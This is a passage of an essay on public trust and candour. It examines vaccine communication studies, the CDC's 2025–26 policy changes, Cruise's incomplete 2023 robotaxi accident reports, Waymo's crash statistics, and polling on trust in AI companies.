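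Public opinion of vaccines in the Philippines has mostly recovered. The Vaccine Confidence Project's *The Philippines* reports that 92% of people surveyed in 2024 thought vaccines were safe, compared with 98% in 2015. These figures include everyone who agreed, however weakly, so they are not comparable with Larson's figures for strong agreement.

Vaccination has not followed the same course. WHO and UNICEF estimate that first-dose measles coverage in the Philippines fell to 64% in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and recovered to 81% in 2023. By 2025 it had dropped to 72%, well below both the world figure of 84% (UN News, 2026) and the country's level at the height of the Dengvaxia scandal. The health service reported a ten-month shortage of measles vaccine that year. WHO and UNICEF are still waiting for the full results of a 2025 household survey, which could change the estimate.

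## COVID-19 vaccines, admissions of bad news and changes of messenger

In the Dengvaxia scandal, Filipino parents heard about the vaccine's danger only after their children had received it. Their reaction is therefore a poor guide to what happens when health officials admit a vaccine's drawbacks at the start, and a weak reason for officials to say as little as possible about the drawbacks of the next one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could test the effect of early admissions with experiments.

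### Candour and vagueness about a new vaccine

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of describing a vaccine. In preregistered experiments, the researchers randomly assigned more than 13,000 participants, half Danish and half American, to read vague reassurance, open information about the vaccine's good features or open information about its bad ones. They then measured participants' willingness to take the vaccine and trust in the health authorities.

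Telling people openly about a COVID-19 vaccine's drawbacks made them less willing to take it but raised their trust in the authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered their trust and increased their belief in conspiracy theories.

It makes sense that acceptance and trust moved in opposite directions. Learning that a vaccine has drawbacks gives people a reason to want it less, and anyone whose willingness stayed the same would have been ignoring the information. Admitting the drawbacks also suggests that the authorities do not hide bad news, because people assume that health officials want high uptake and lose by discouraging it. An official who judged the message only by uptake would consider it a failure, even though people had believed it.

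Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* quotes Petersen saying that openness "ensures long-term trust". The experiments measured trust soon after people read a short text, so they support a narrower conclusion. With thousands of participants in each country, they could also detect effects too small to matter much in practice.

A British experiment from April 2021 found a smaller benefit. According to The Communication Initiative, 2,928 adults each read one of three messages. One came from the National Health Service website and simply called the vaccines safe and effective, and another was a lightly edited version of it. The third, a balanced message, presented vaccination as a personal choice and described how well the vaccines worked, how common side effects were and what remained uncertain.

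The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that people found the balanced message no less trustworthy than the persuasive one, and that those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccines found it slightly more trustworthy. In the earlier surveys about nuclear power, good news had the least effect on people who already distrusted the industry. A message that includes the bad news may work better with such people, though the gain in the vaccine case was slight.

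### The pauses of 2021

In March 2021, doctors reported rare but dangerous blood clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine. Denmark stopped using it on 11 March, and most European governments soon did the same. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency declared the vaccine safe, and most of those governments resumed using it. The United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 13 April because of similar clots and lifted the pause ten days later.

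*Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) used a survey that was already under way in Luxembourg and neighbouring areas when the European agency issued its statement. Willingness to get vaccinated had been falling steeply in the days before the statement. The study compared people who answered just before it with people who answered just after, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, and found that willingness had substantially recovered. But governments brought the vaccine back at almost the same time, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the agency's statement from that of the governments' decision.

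Other European studies also found that the damage was limited. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* estimates that the suspension raised hesitancy by 4 percentage points in the following week, and that most of the effect then disappeared. *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, which covers more than 35,000 people in 28 countries, reports that hesitancy had been growing since vaccination began and that the AstraZeneca controversy added only a little to it.

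The American pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine had mixed effects, which depended on how much people trusted the public health authorities. According to *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, only 66% of respondents had heard of the pause, and 44% of those could name blood clots as the reason without a prompt. Hesitancy among unvaccinated people had been rising before the pause and levelled off after it. However, people put off by the pause were less inclined towards all the vaccines, not only Johnson & Johnson's. They may already have been the most doubtful.

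These studies partly agree with the experiments by Petersen and colleagues. Bad news briefly lowered acceptance. The predicted gain in trust is harder to find, and trust in the relevant institutions was gradually declining across Europe at the time. This does not refute the experiments, because nobody could observe how the same public would have reacted if officials had kept quiet about the clots and the press had found out.

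A pause is stronger evidence than a leaflet that officials take side effects seriously, because they give up vaccinations in the middle of an epidemic. But it also suggests that the danger may be large enough to justify losing those vaccinations. Denmark went furthest and dropped both vaccines from its general programme that spring. Even so, about four-fifths of its population had received two doses of some COVID-19 vaccine by early 2022. Danes had unusually high trust in their authorities before the pandemic, so officials elsewhere could not count on the same result.

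### New leaders and new advice at the CDC

Americans later had to decide whether to keep trusting the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that recommends vaccines, under very different leadership. In February 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned for years against what he saw as unsafe vaccines, became health secretary, with authority over the CDC. That June he replaced the whole committee of outside experts that advised the agency on vaccines, saying its members had too many ties to industry.

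In November 2025 the CDC changed its web page on autism, which had said that studies showed no link with vaccines. The new text said that studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. In January 2026 the agency cut its routine childhood vaccine schedule from 17 diseases to 11. Kennedy predicted that the new schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". His supporters wanted more choice for parents and closer scrutiny of vaccine safety. Many doctors and medical associations replied that the evidence on safety had not changed and that more children would fall ill.

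The health research organization KFF (2026) asked 1,426 adults about the new schedule in a January 2026 poll. About half had heard at least something about it. Of these, 53% said it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14% said it made them trust the agencies more. Even supporters of Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement split almost equally, with 28% saying more and 27% saying less.

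KFF has also repeatedly asked whether people trust the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. The figures for all adults in 2023 and 2025 come from Audacy's *Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years*.

| Trusted the CDC on vaccines | September 2023 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 63% | 50% | 47% |
| Democrats | 88% | 64% | 55% |
| Republicans | About 40% | About 40% | 43% |

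Republicans had lost trust in the CDC earlier. In 2020, 90% of them trusted it for information about the coronavirus, according to KFF. By July 2026, about half of the public trusted the agency on vaccines, with similar levels among Democrats and Republicans.

A different poll recorded a steeper fall over a shorter time. *One Year In* (2026), from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that the share of adults who trusted the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later. Republican voters were the only group whose trust rose, from 63% to 67%, according to PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC’s public health recommendations* (2026).

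The two polls give different figures for Republicans in 2026 (43% and 67%), probably because they asked different questions. KFF asked about vaccine information, while the Harvard poll asked about health recommendations in general, which by then included popular advice to eat less sugar and highly processed food. A Republican could trust the agency on diet but doubt it on vaccines.

### Does trust follow the record or the people in charge?

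In early 2025, KFF found that trust in the CDC had recently risen among Republicans and fallen among Democrats. Both groups were looking at the same record, so if trust depended only on that record, their opinions should have moved in the same direction. The split fits the idea that people trust those who seem to share their values, since the new leaders had had little time to build a record.

Later changes are harder to explain by party loyalty. Democrats' trust fell another nine points between September 2025 and January 2026, when the CDC had the same leaders but changed its web page and its schedule. Republicans' trust on vaccines was about the same under the new leadership in January 2026 as it had been in 2023 under a Democratic president. The CDC lost the trust of many Democrats without regaining that of many Republicans, much as Slovic's asymmetry principle would predict.

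Republicans' earlier loss of trust also began while Donald Trump was president, so having one's own party in power is not enough to preserve trust. Trump and the agency often disagreed in public about the pandemic, and many Republicans may have sided with him even though his appointees ran the agency.

An experiment offers better evidence that the CDC's words themselves affected trust. For *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), the psychologist Robert Böhm and colleagues split 2,989 American adults into three groups, which saw the agency's old web page on autism, the new one or neither. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that readers of the new page thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar whatever their politics.

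The CDC lost trust by admitting doubt about vaccines, which looks like the opposite of what Petersen and colleagues found. But unlike the messages in their study, the CDC's message included a claim that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Readers who believed this had an obvious reason to trust health authorities less. The message was also not much of a statement against interest, because the CDC's new leaders were criticizing their predecessors and had little to lose.

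The page was also a poor guide to the evidence, as large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, who worked on the experiment, says in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) that stressing uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create too much doubt. The researchers accept openness about uncertainty but want officials to keep it in proportion to the evidence.

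It is hard to tell from the polls whether people distrust leaders for their record or their values, because people infer one from the other. In the Harvard poll, 68% agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations. Someone who agrees may be objecting to the beliefs themselves or to the quality of the resulting advice. Both reasons probably mattered, with the leaders' perceived values mattering more in early 2025 and their decisions mattering more later.

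Many people also judge an agency's staff separately from its leaders. SSRS's *A new poll shows who Americans trust over the CDC* describes a University of Pennsylvania survey in which people had more confidence in career scientists at federal agencies than in those agencies' political leaders. On vaccines, they were also readier to take the advice of the American Academy of Pediatrics than that of the CDC. But in KFF's 2026 polling, about six in ten Republicans trusted Kennedy or Trump for health information, more than trusted the CDC on vaccines.

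Doctors remained the most trusted source in both parties. Even among parents who supported Kennedy's movement, more trusted their child's pediatrician on vaccines than trusted Kennedy. Parents can question a family doctor face to face, and they can usually judge the doctor's record for themselves because they have seen the doctor treat their family before.

State and local health departments lost trust although their leaders had not changed. Between 2025 and 2026, trust in state departments fell from 80% to 66% and trust in local ones from 82% to 70%, according to the de Beaumont Foundation. Distrust may have spread from the federal agencies, whose advice the departments had long passed on. The decline may also reflect a general loss of trust in public bodies, or disputes between states and the federal government over vaccines.

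### From COVID-19 vaccines to childhood vaccines

Opinions of COVID-19 vaccines seem to have affected opinions of older vaccines, but not in the same direction for everyone. *Attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines may have “spilled over” to other, unrelated vaccines* compares American surveys from before and after the pandemic. Liberals became more favourable to the flu, chickenpox, MMR and HPV vaccines (HPV is a virus that can cause cancer), while conservatives became less favourable to them. Each side may have generalized from its view of the COVID-19 vaccines, or vaccination as a whole may have become a sign of political loyalty. Comparing surveys from two periods cannot show which explanation is correct.

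*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of this group thought important information had been missing, for instance about harms and uncertainties. Their answers fit the results of the Danish and American experiments, but people often do not know what changed their minds.

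Most Americans still distinguish between vaccines. In KFF's January 2026 poll, only 28% of Republicans were confident that COVID-19 vaccines were safe for children, but at least 80% were confident about the MMR and polio vaccines. General opinion of childhood vaccines is also no lower than before the pandemic. The share of adults who called them "very safe" was 54% in 2019, 70% in 2022 and 57% in 2026.

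Vaccination itself has declined. The CDC reports that 95.2% of US kindergarten pupils had received both MMR doses in 2019–20 and 92.5% in 2024–25. Over the same period, the share with an exemption from at least one required vaccine rose from about 2.5% to 3.6%. The Philippines had the reverse pattern after Dengvaxia, as opinion collapsed but the best estimates showed no fall in vaccination. Average American opinion can hide a small group of parents who refuse vaccines, and a few such parents in every hundred are enough to lower coverage by this much.

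Distrust of COVID-19 vaccines is unlikely to have caused the whole decline, given its timing. MMR coverage had already fallen to 93.9% in 2020–21, and most of those pupils had started school before any COVID-19 vaccine was available. Closed clinics and missed appointments better explain that year's fall. By 2021–22 coverage was down to 93.5%, so more than three-fifths of the decline happened within two years.

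Vaccination coverage did not recover after clinics reopened, and exemptions rose every year after 2020–21. Growing refusal explains this better than clinic closures do. COVID-19 may not have caused all of the refusal, since exemptions were already rising before the pandemic. The rest of the decline involved children without exemptions, some of whom had fallen behind on their vaccines or lacked the right paperwork.

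Kennedy's changes came too late to affect the 2024–25 figures, because those pupils started school before he took office. The effect of the changes on later years is still unclear. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) notes that the new federal policies coincided with falling vaccination, more exemptions and a major return of measles, but vaccination had begun falling well before them.

Parents may also delay vaccines without refusing them. In autumn 2026 KFF found that about half of parents wrongly believed it was healthier to space vaccines out. Trump had recently issued an executive order calling for the MMR vaccine to be split into three, given at separate visits. A child on such a schedule would wait longer for full protection. Parents who follow it might do so because they trust the government, whereas the English parents who paid for separate measles vaccines two decades earlier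 did so because they distrusted theirs.

### Acceptance now or credibility later

An official who admits a drawback may lose some vaccinations today. One who hides it risks losing more in future if the truth comes out. Suppose an admission would lower uptake by C percentage points now, the drawback has a probability p of becoming public anyway, and exposure would then lower uptake of each of n later vaccines by L points. If all the vaccines are equally important and candour itself does no harm later, candour preserves more uptake overall when:

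p × n × L > C

If admitting bad news lowers acceptance by 5 points now, and exposure of concealed bad news would lower acceptance of each of three later vaccines by 4 points, candour is better whenever the chance of exposure is above 5 ÷ 12, or about 42%. These figures are invented, but the chance of exposure is probably much higher than 42% for a vaccine that millions of people take. Doctors across Europe noticed the AstraZeneca clots within weeks. Candour may also lower acceptance less immediately than officials fear, if vague reassurance produces as little acceptance as it did in Denmark and the United States.

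The calculation leaves out people who would be harmed because nobody warned them. It also treats uptake as the only aim, although a parent who declines a vaccine after hearing an honest account of its risks has at least made an informed choice.

British researchers tested whether admitting uncertainty about COVID-19 vaccines helps preserve trust when conflicting information appears later. In their experiment with 328 adults, some read a confident government announcement about how well the vaccines worked, and others read one that admitted uncertainty. Both groups then received conflicting information. Those who had read the confident version lost more trust in the government and more willingness to get vaccinated, by about a third of a standard deviation in each case. The experiment was small, and it did not follow participants to see whether the difference affected their next real decision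 about vaccination.

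## Driverless cars after Cruise's incomplete accident report

Outsiders can check the safety of driverless taxis against injury counts, which they can do for few other AI products. Police record human drivers' crashes, and a federal order requires driverless-car companies to report theirs. Comparing the two records works only if the companies report honestly. In October 2023 Cruise, a San Francisco company mostly owned by General Motors, left the worst part of an accident out of its reports.

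### What the car did

The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the accident from the car's data.

On the night of 2 October a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against a red signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her, threw her into the path of an empty Cruise taxi and fled. The taxi began to brake about a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 miles per hour. It stopped briefly, then drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath.

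The software had wrongly located the woman at the side of the car, so the car tried to pull over instead of making the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal collision. It was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stopped, but a map error kept the software from detecting this.

Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But an alert driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

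### What Cruise told journalists and regulators

Early news reports blamed the taxi and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a video that proved them wrong, and its executives concentrated on correcting them. The press office told reporters that the taxi had stopped completely as soon as it hit the woman. The staff who wrote this statement did not yet know about the dragging.

Cruise's senior leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning but decided not to change the company's public statement. One person recalled their reasoning as "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". That afternoon, staff were still telling reporters that the taxi had come to a complete stop, and showed them a video that ended before it reached the woman. On 5 October, *Forbes* asked Cruise about the dragging. It got no answer and published a local politician's account the next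 day.

Cruise also briefed officials on 3 October. Its staff planned to show the full video and rely on it to convey what had happened, so they did not mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees car safety nationally, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars. In a later meeting the video played properly, and San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials noticed the car's second movement and asked about it.

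According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise sent the agency the full video on 3 October but left the dragging out of that day's required written report and another on 11 October. A bad connection cannot explain these omissions. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.

Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

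The two accounts are hard to reconcile. A company may accept a charge partly to avoid a trial, and Cruise probably would not have sent NHTSA the video if it wanted to hide the dragging. But Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and heard only its side. The evidence that Cruise withheld information from journalists is clearer, because its leaders discussed telling them about the dragging and decided against it.

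### Damage from the accident and from the account

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the car's behaviour raised doubts about how Cruise's other cars would respond to accidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's incomplete accident report had hindered the department's oversight. Most of the later official action concerned only the incomplete report.

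| Consequence | Reason |
|---|---|
| California suspends the driverless permits, October 2023 | Car's behaviour and company's account |
| Cruise recalls 950 driving systems, November 2023 | Car's behaviour |
| California Public Utilities Commission penalty of $112,500, June 2024 | Company's account |
| NHTSA penalty of $1.5 million, September 2024 | Company's account |
| Criminal fine of $500,000, November 2024 | Company's account |

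Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million, all for what it told officials or failed to tell them. Cruise had first offered $75,000 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. In a January 2024 ruling, the commission asked why Cruise should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details, or $112,500 in total. Cruise later agreed to pay that amount, according to Claims Journal (2024).

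The omission also put other people at risk. On 3 October Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had fixed the software. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify taking them off. The Department of Motor Vehicles might have disagreed, but it did not yet know about the dragging. Cars with the same fault stayed on San Francisco's streets for three more weeks.

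Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been candid, because the department would still have been concerned about the car. But Cruise had a software fix by early November, so honesty might have made the suspension much shorter. Voluntarily taking the cars off the road on 3 October would also have been a costly signal that Cruise put safety first.

Vogt resigned in November 2023, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce the next month. It never reopened its driverless service to the public. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. The scandal had set Cruise back a year against its competitors, but it was not the only reason the business closed.

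### How safe Waymo's cars are

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept its permits and expanded. It regularly publishes comparisons of its cars with human drivers. The latest covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault. The totals in the first three rows below follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

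| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

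Chance alone cannot explain these differences. If the human figures are right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in all injury crashes is about 79% to 85%. The interval for serious crashes is wider, roughly 85% to 99%, because Waymo had only three such crashes.

These intervals do not account for errors in the human figures. Waymo raises its estimate of human injury crashes because people do not report 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be smaller, but still about 74%.

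Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal. Their most recent paper there covered 56.7 million miles, so the newest results apply a reviewed method to data the journal's reviewers had not seen. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. They still have to trust Waymo to report its crashes, but Waymo must do so under the same federal order that Cruise broke, and it knows the consequences Cruise faced.

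### What critics say about the comparison

Comparing Waymo with the average human driver favors Waymo in some respects, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many who drive old cars. A passenger choosing between Waymo and an ordinary taxi would rather know how it compares with a sober professional in a modern car. If such drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's reduction would be 64% instead of 82%.

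Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its effect on current road safety. It also says that no public data give both crashes and mileage for taxis or for sober drivers. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have compared Waymo's insurance claims with those for the newest human-driven cars.

The choice of city also affects the result. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities are close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Most of the gap comes from the human drivers' rate, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

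Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures also cannot show much about deaths. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three over this distance. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates called the data incomplete when Waymo published an earlier set of results.

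The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reported Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was sceptical because crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

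The institute is a more independent messenger than Waymo, although Waymo names the institute's chief research officer as a research partner. The institute's result makes it hard to dismiss Waymo's record as a product of the company's own method. Waymo is very probably much safer than the average human driver on the roads where it operates.

Waymo went further in a statement on 24 September 2026, calling the data "unequivocal" and saying that at least 841 people had avoided injury. To get that number, Waymo estimated how many crashes had been prevented and assumed that each would have injured at least one person. The company's methods page is more careful and says that no perfect comparison exists. Someone who reads only the statement could be too certain of a claim that is broadly true.

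### Whether the public has noticed

*Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports on surveys by AAA, an American motoring association. The share of drivers who would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December, then rose to 73% by April 2018, after an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in March. People were judging the whole technology, so the rise looks like a spillover from the Uber crash, though other accidents were also in the news.

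Later surveys sorted drivers into those who trusted self-driving cars, those who feared them and those who were unsure. The share who feared them rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*. The Cruise accident cannot have caused that increase, because AAA published the 2023 survey months earlier.

Tesla may have contributed more than Cruise to the public's growing fear of self-driving cars. Investigators were then looking into crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which assists a human driver but cannot replace one. Many people confuse such systems with driverless ones. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without any supervision. People who make this mistake will count a Tesla crash as evidence against driverless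 cars such as Waymo's.

Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 9% of drivers trusted self-driving cars in both 2023 and 2024, before and after the Cruise scandal. In 2025, 13% trusted them and six in ten were still afraid. Waymo had by then published favourable results from millions of miles of driving, but these seem to have had little effect on national opinion. Many drivers had probably never seen them. AAA's survey also asked about self-driving cars in general, and a driver who believed Waymo's figures could still distrust other companies.

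Trust and enthusiasm also moved in different directions. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of drivers interested in the development of self-driving cars fell from 18% to 13%. More wanted carmakers to improve the safety systems in ordinary cars.

### Riders and residents

In 2019 only 19% of Americans would have been comfortable putting their children or other relatives in a self-driving car, and AAA's Greg Brannon said that "hands-on exposure" would ease such fears (Insurance Journal, 2019). The market researcher J.D. Power has since found that people who have ridden in a robotaxi are much more confident in the technology than those who have not.

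People who already trust driverless cars may be more likely to ride in them, which can produce a large gap in trust between riders and non-riders even if riding changes nobody's mind. Suppose 30% of a city's residents trust the cars before the service opens, and half of them try it, as do a tenth of the others. Riders then make up 22% of the city, and 68% of them already trusted the cars, compared with 19% of non-riders. To measure the effect of riding, researchers would need to give free rides to people chosen at random, or at least question the same people before and after their first trip.

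San Francisco offers somewhat better evidence because polls there include non-riders. GrowSF, a local political group founded by technology workers, found that fewer than half of voters supported driverless cars in September 2023, just before the Cruise accident in the city. By July 2025, about two-thirds did. Support in San Francisco rose far more than trust did nationally.

Two years of sharing the streets with Waymo's cars plausibly increased residents' support. They could gain confidence by seeing how the cars behaved at crossings, without relying on the company's word or statistics. But Waymo also opened to everyone in the city during those years, so people may have come to support it because it was useful. The poll results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

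### Whether Cruise's conduct hurt Waymo

These surveys show no sign that Cruise caused a lasting loss of trust in Waymo, though none included a question about this. National trust was already so low in 2023 that it had little room to fall, and a yearly survey could miss a brief drop. In San Francisco, support might have risen even faster without the scandal.

Regulators also treated the companies separately. The state commission that penalised Cruise allowed Waymo to expand into Los Angeles in March 2024, five months after the accident. Waymo did face closer scrutiny, but it had also had crashes of its own.

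This differs from the Hamaoka case, where one operator's conduct gave people a reason to doubt the screening of every reactor in Japan. Cruise misled its regulators for weeks, but they found out, stopped the service and punished the company. Somebody who followed the story could reasonably have come to trust the reporting system more, even while trusting Cruise less. Residents could also tell the companies apart by the name on the car, which may have kept some distrust of Cruise from spreading to other companies. However, experiments have found that people sometimes blame AI in general for one system's failure.

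### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

Federal agencies have since begun investigating Waymo's own conduct. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry after a video showed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The school district in Austin then reported about 20 similar violations. Waymo recalled its software in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board began a separate investigation in January 2026.

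The cars had hurt no children in these incidents, so the violations did not appear in Waymo's injury statistics. A company can have an excellent injury record and still repeat a dangerous mistake that has not yet injured anyone. Parents in Austin had good reason to worry about how the cars behaved around buses, even if they accepted every figure Waymo published.

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened another investigation. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, and that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. Citing its own computer model, Waymo added that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

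Waymo was much more forthcoming than Cruise had been, since it disclosed the impact and the speed. But the public could not check Waymo's claim about the human driver, which also covered only what happened once the child appeared. A careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time, and NHTSA set out to examine whether the car should have been more cautious there.

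AAA's 2025 survey came before all these incidents, so it cannot show how people reacted to them. Waymo still attracted many riders. In August 2026 it opened its services in Dallas and Houston to everyone, after carrying nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston since February. But those riders had asked to join, so little can be learned from their numbers about people who are still afraid.

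## How much the public trusts AI companies, and why

Most people in the United States and Britain think poorly of AI companies as a group, though the figures depend heavily on what the pollster asks. Reputation matters here because a company that says it can keep control of its next AI model has nothing else to offer as support, whereas Waymo can answer doubts about its cars with a count of injuries.

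### What the polls ask

The largest American survey comes from an AI company, Anthropic (2026), which commissioned the pollster YouGov to question 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Trust was higher in the federal government (20%) and independent experts (43%).

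Anthropic's report that people have little trust in AI companies was less against its own interest than it seems. The figure covers the whole industry, and Anthropic presented the survey alongside its own proposals for regulation.

Other polls ask different questions. The annual Bentley-Gallup survey, described in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), covers all businesses that use AI, few of which built it. On 6 May 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults whether they could trust various groups to use AI responsibly. It also continuously surveys whether people trust particular brands to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results of both Morning Consult surveys.

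| Poll | Trust in whom, to do what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 | AI companies, to decide how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them |
| Gallup, 2026 | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 27% trust them "a lot" or "some" |
| Laughlin, May 2026 | AI companies, to use AI responsibly | Distrust leads trust by 14 points |
| Laughlin, April 2026 | Ten AI brands, to do the right thing | Trust leads distrust by 8.5 points on average |

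The last two results point in opposite directions, although the same pollster collected them within weeks of each other. Some people evidently think better of the products they know than of the industry. In the United States, trust exceeds distrust by 18 points for ChatGPT but by only about 9 for its maker, OpenAI. Also, 58% of respondents gave no opinion of the average brand.

The ranking of institutions also changes with the question. AI companies ranked below the federal government in Anthropic's survey but well above it in Morning Consult's, where distrust of the government exceeded trust by 28 points. People may think that companies are competent to use AI but have no right to decide its future for everyone. That would fit Bearth and Siegrist's point that trust depends on what an institution is being trusted to do.

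Gallup's 27% was down from 31% a year earlier but still above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Morning Consult's average for AI brands rose from about 6 points in January 2025 to 12 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026.

Meanwhile, the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Using a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that someone trusts it, and even weaker evidence that they trust the company that made it.

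AI also seems more popular than the leaders of AI companies. In early October 2026, 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). Later that month, Johnson (2026) wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters did not trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's best interests.

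None of these questions measures whether people believe a particular safety claim. In *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), YouGov comes closer by asking Britons about AI companies' ability to control their models and prevent hackers from using them. But someone who doubts the industry's ability in general could still believe one company's claim about one model.

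In Morning Consult's May survey, only 13% of respondents agreed that AI companies are upfront about their products' limitations and risks, while 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or play down legitimate concerns. At least 54% agreed with neither statement, so most had not clearly made up their minds.

In a direct test, researchers would show one group a company's claim about one model and ask how likely it was to be true. A comparison group would read the same claim attributed to a different source, much as Frewer and colleagues varied the source of information about GM beer and yoghurt.

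### Distrust of institutions in general

People distrust many organizations besides AI companies. Morning Consult asked about 16 possible users of AI, and Americans on balance trusted only themselves, their families and their friends to use it responsibly. Distrust exceeded trust by 22 points for news organizations and by 1 point even for hospitals and other healthcare providers. Anyone who distrusts nearly every large organization will distrust AI companies whatever they do.

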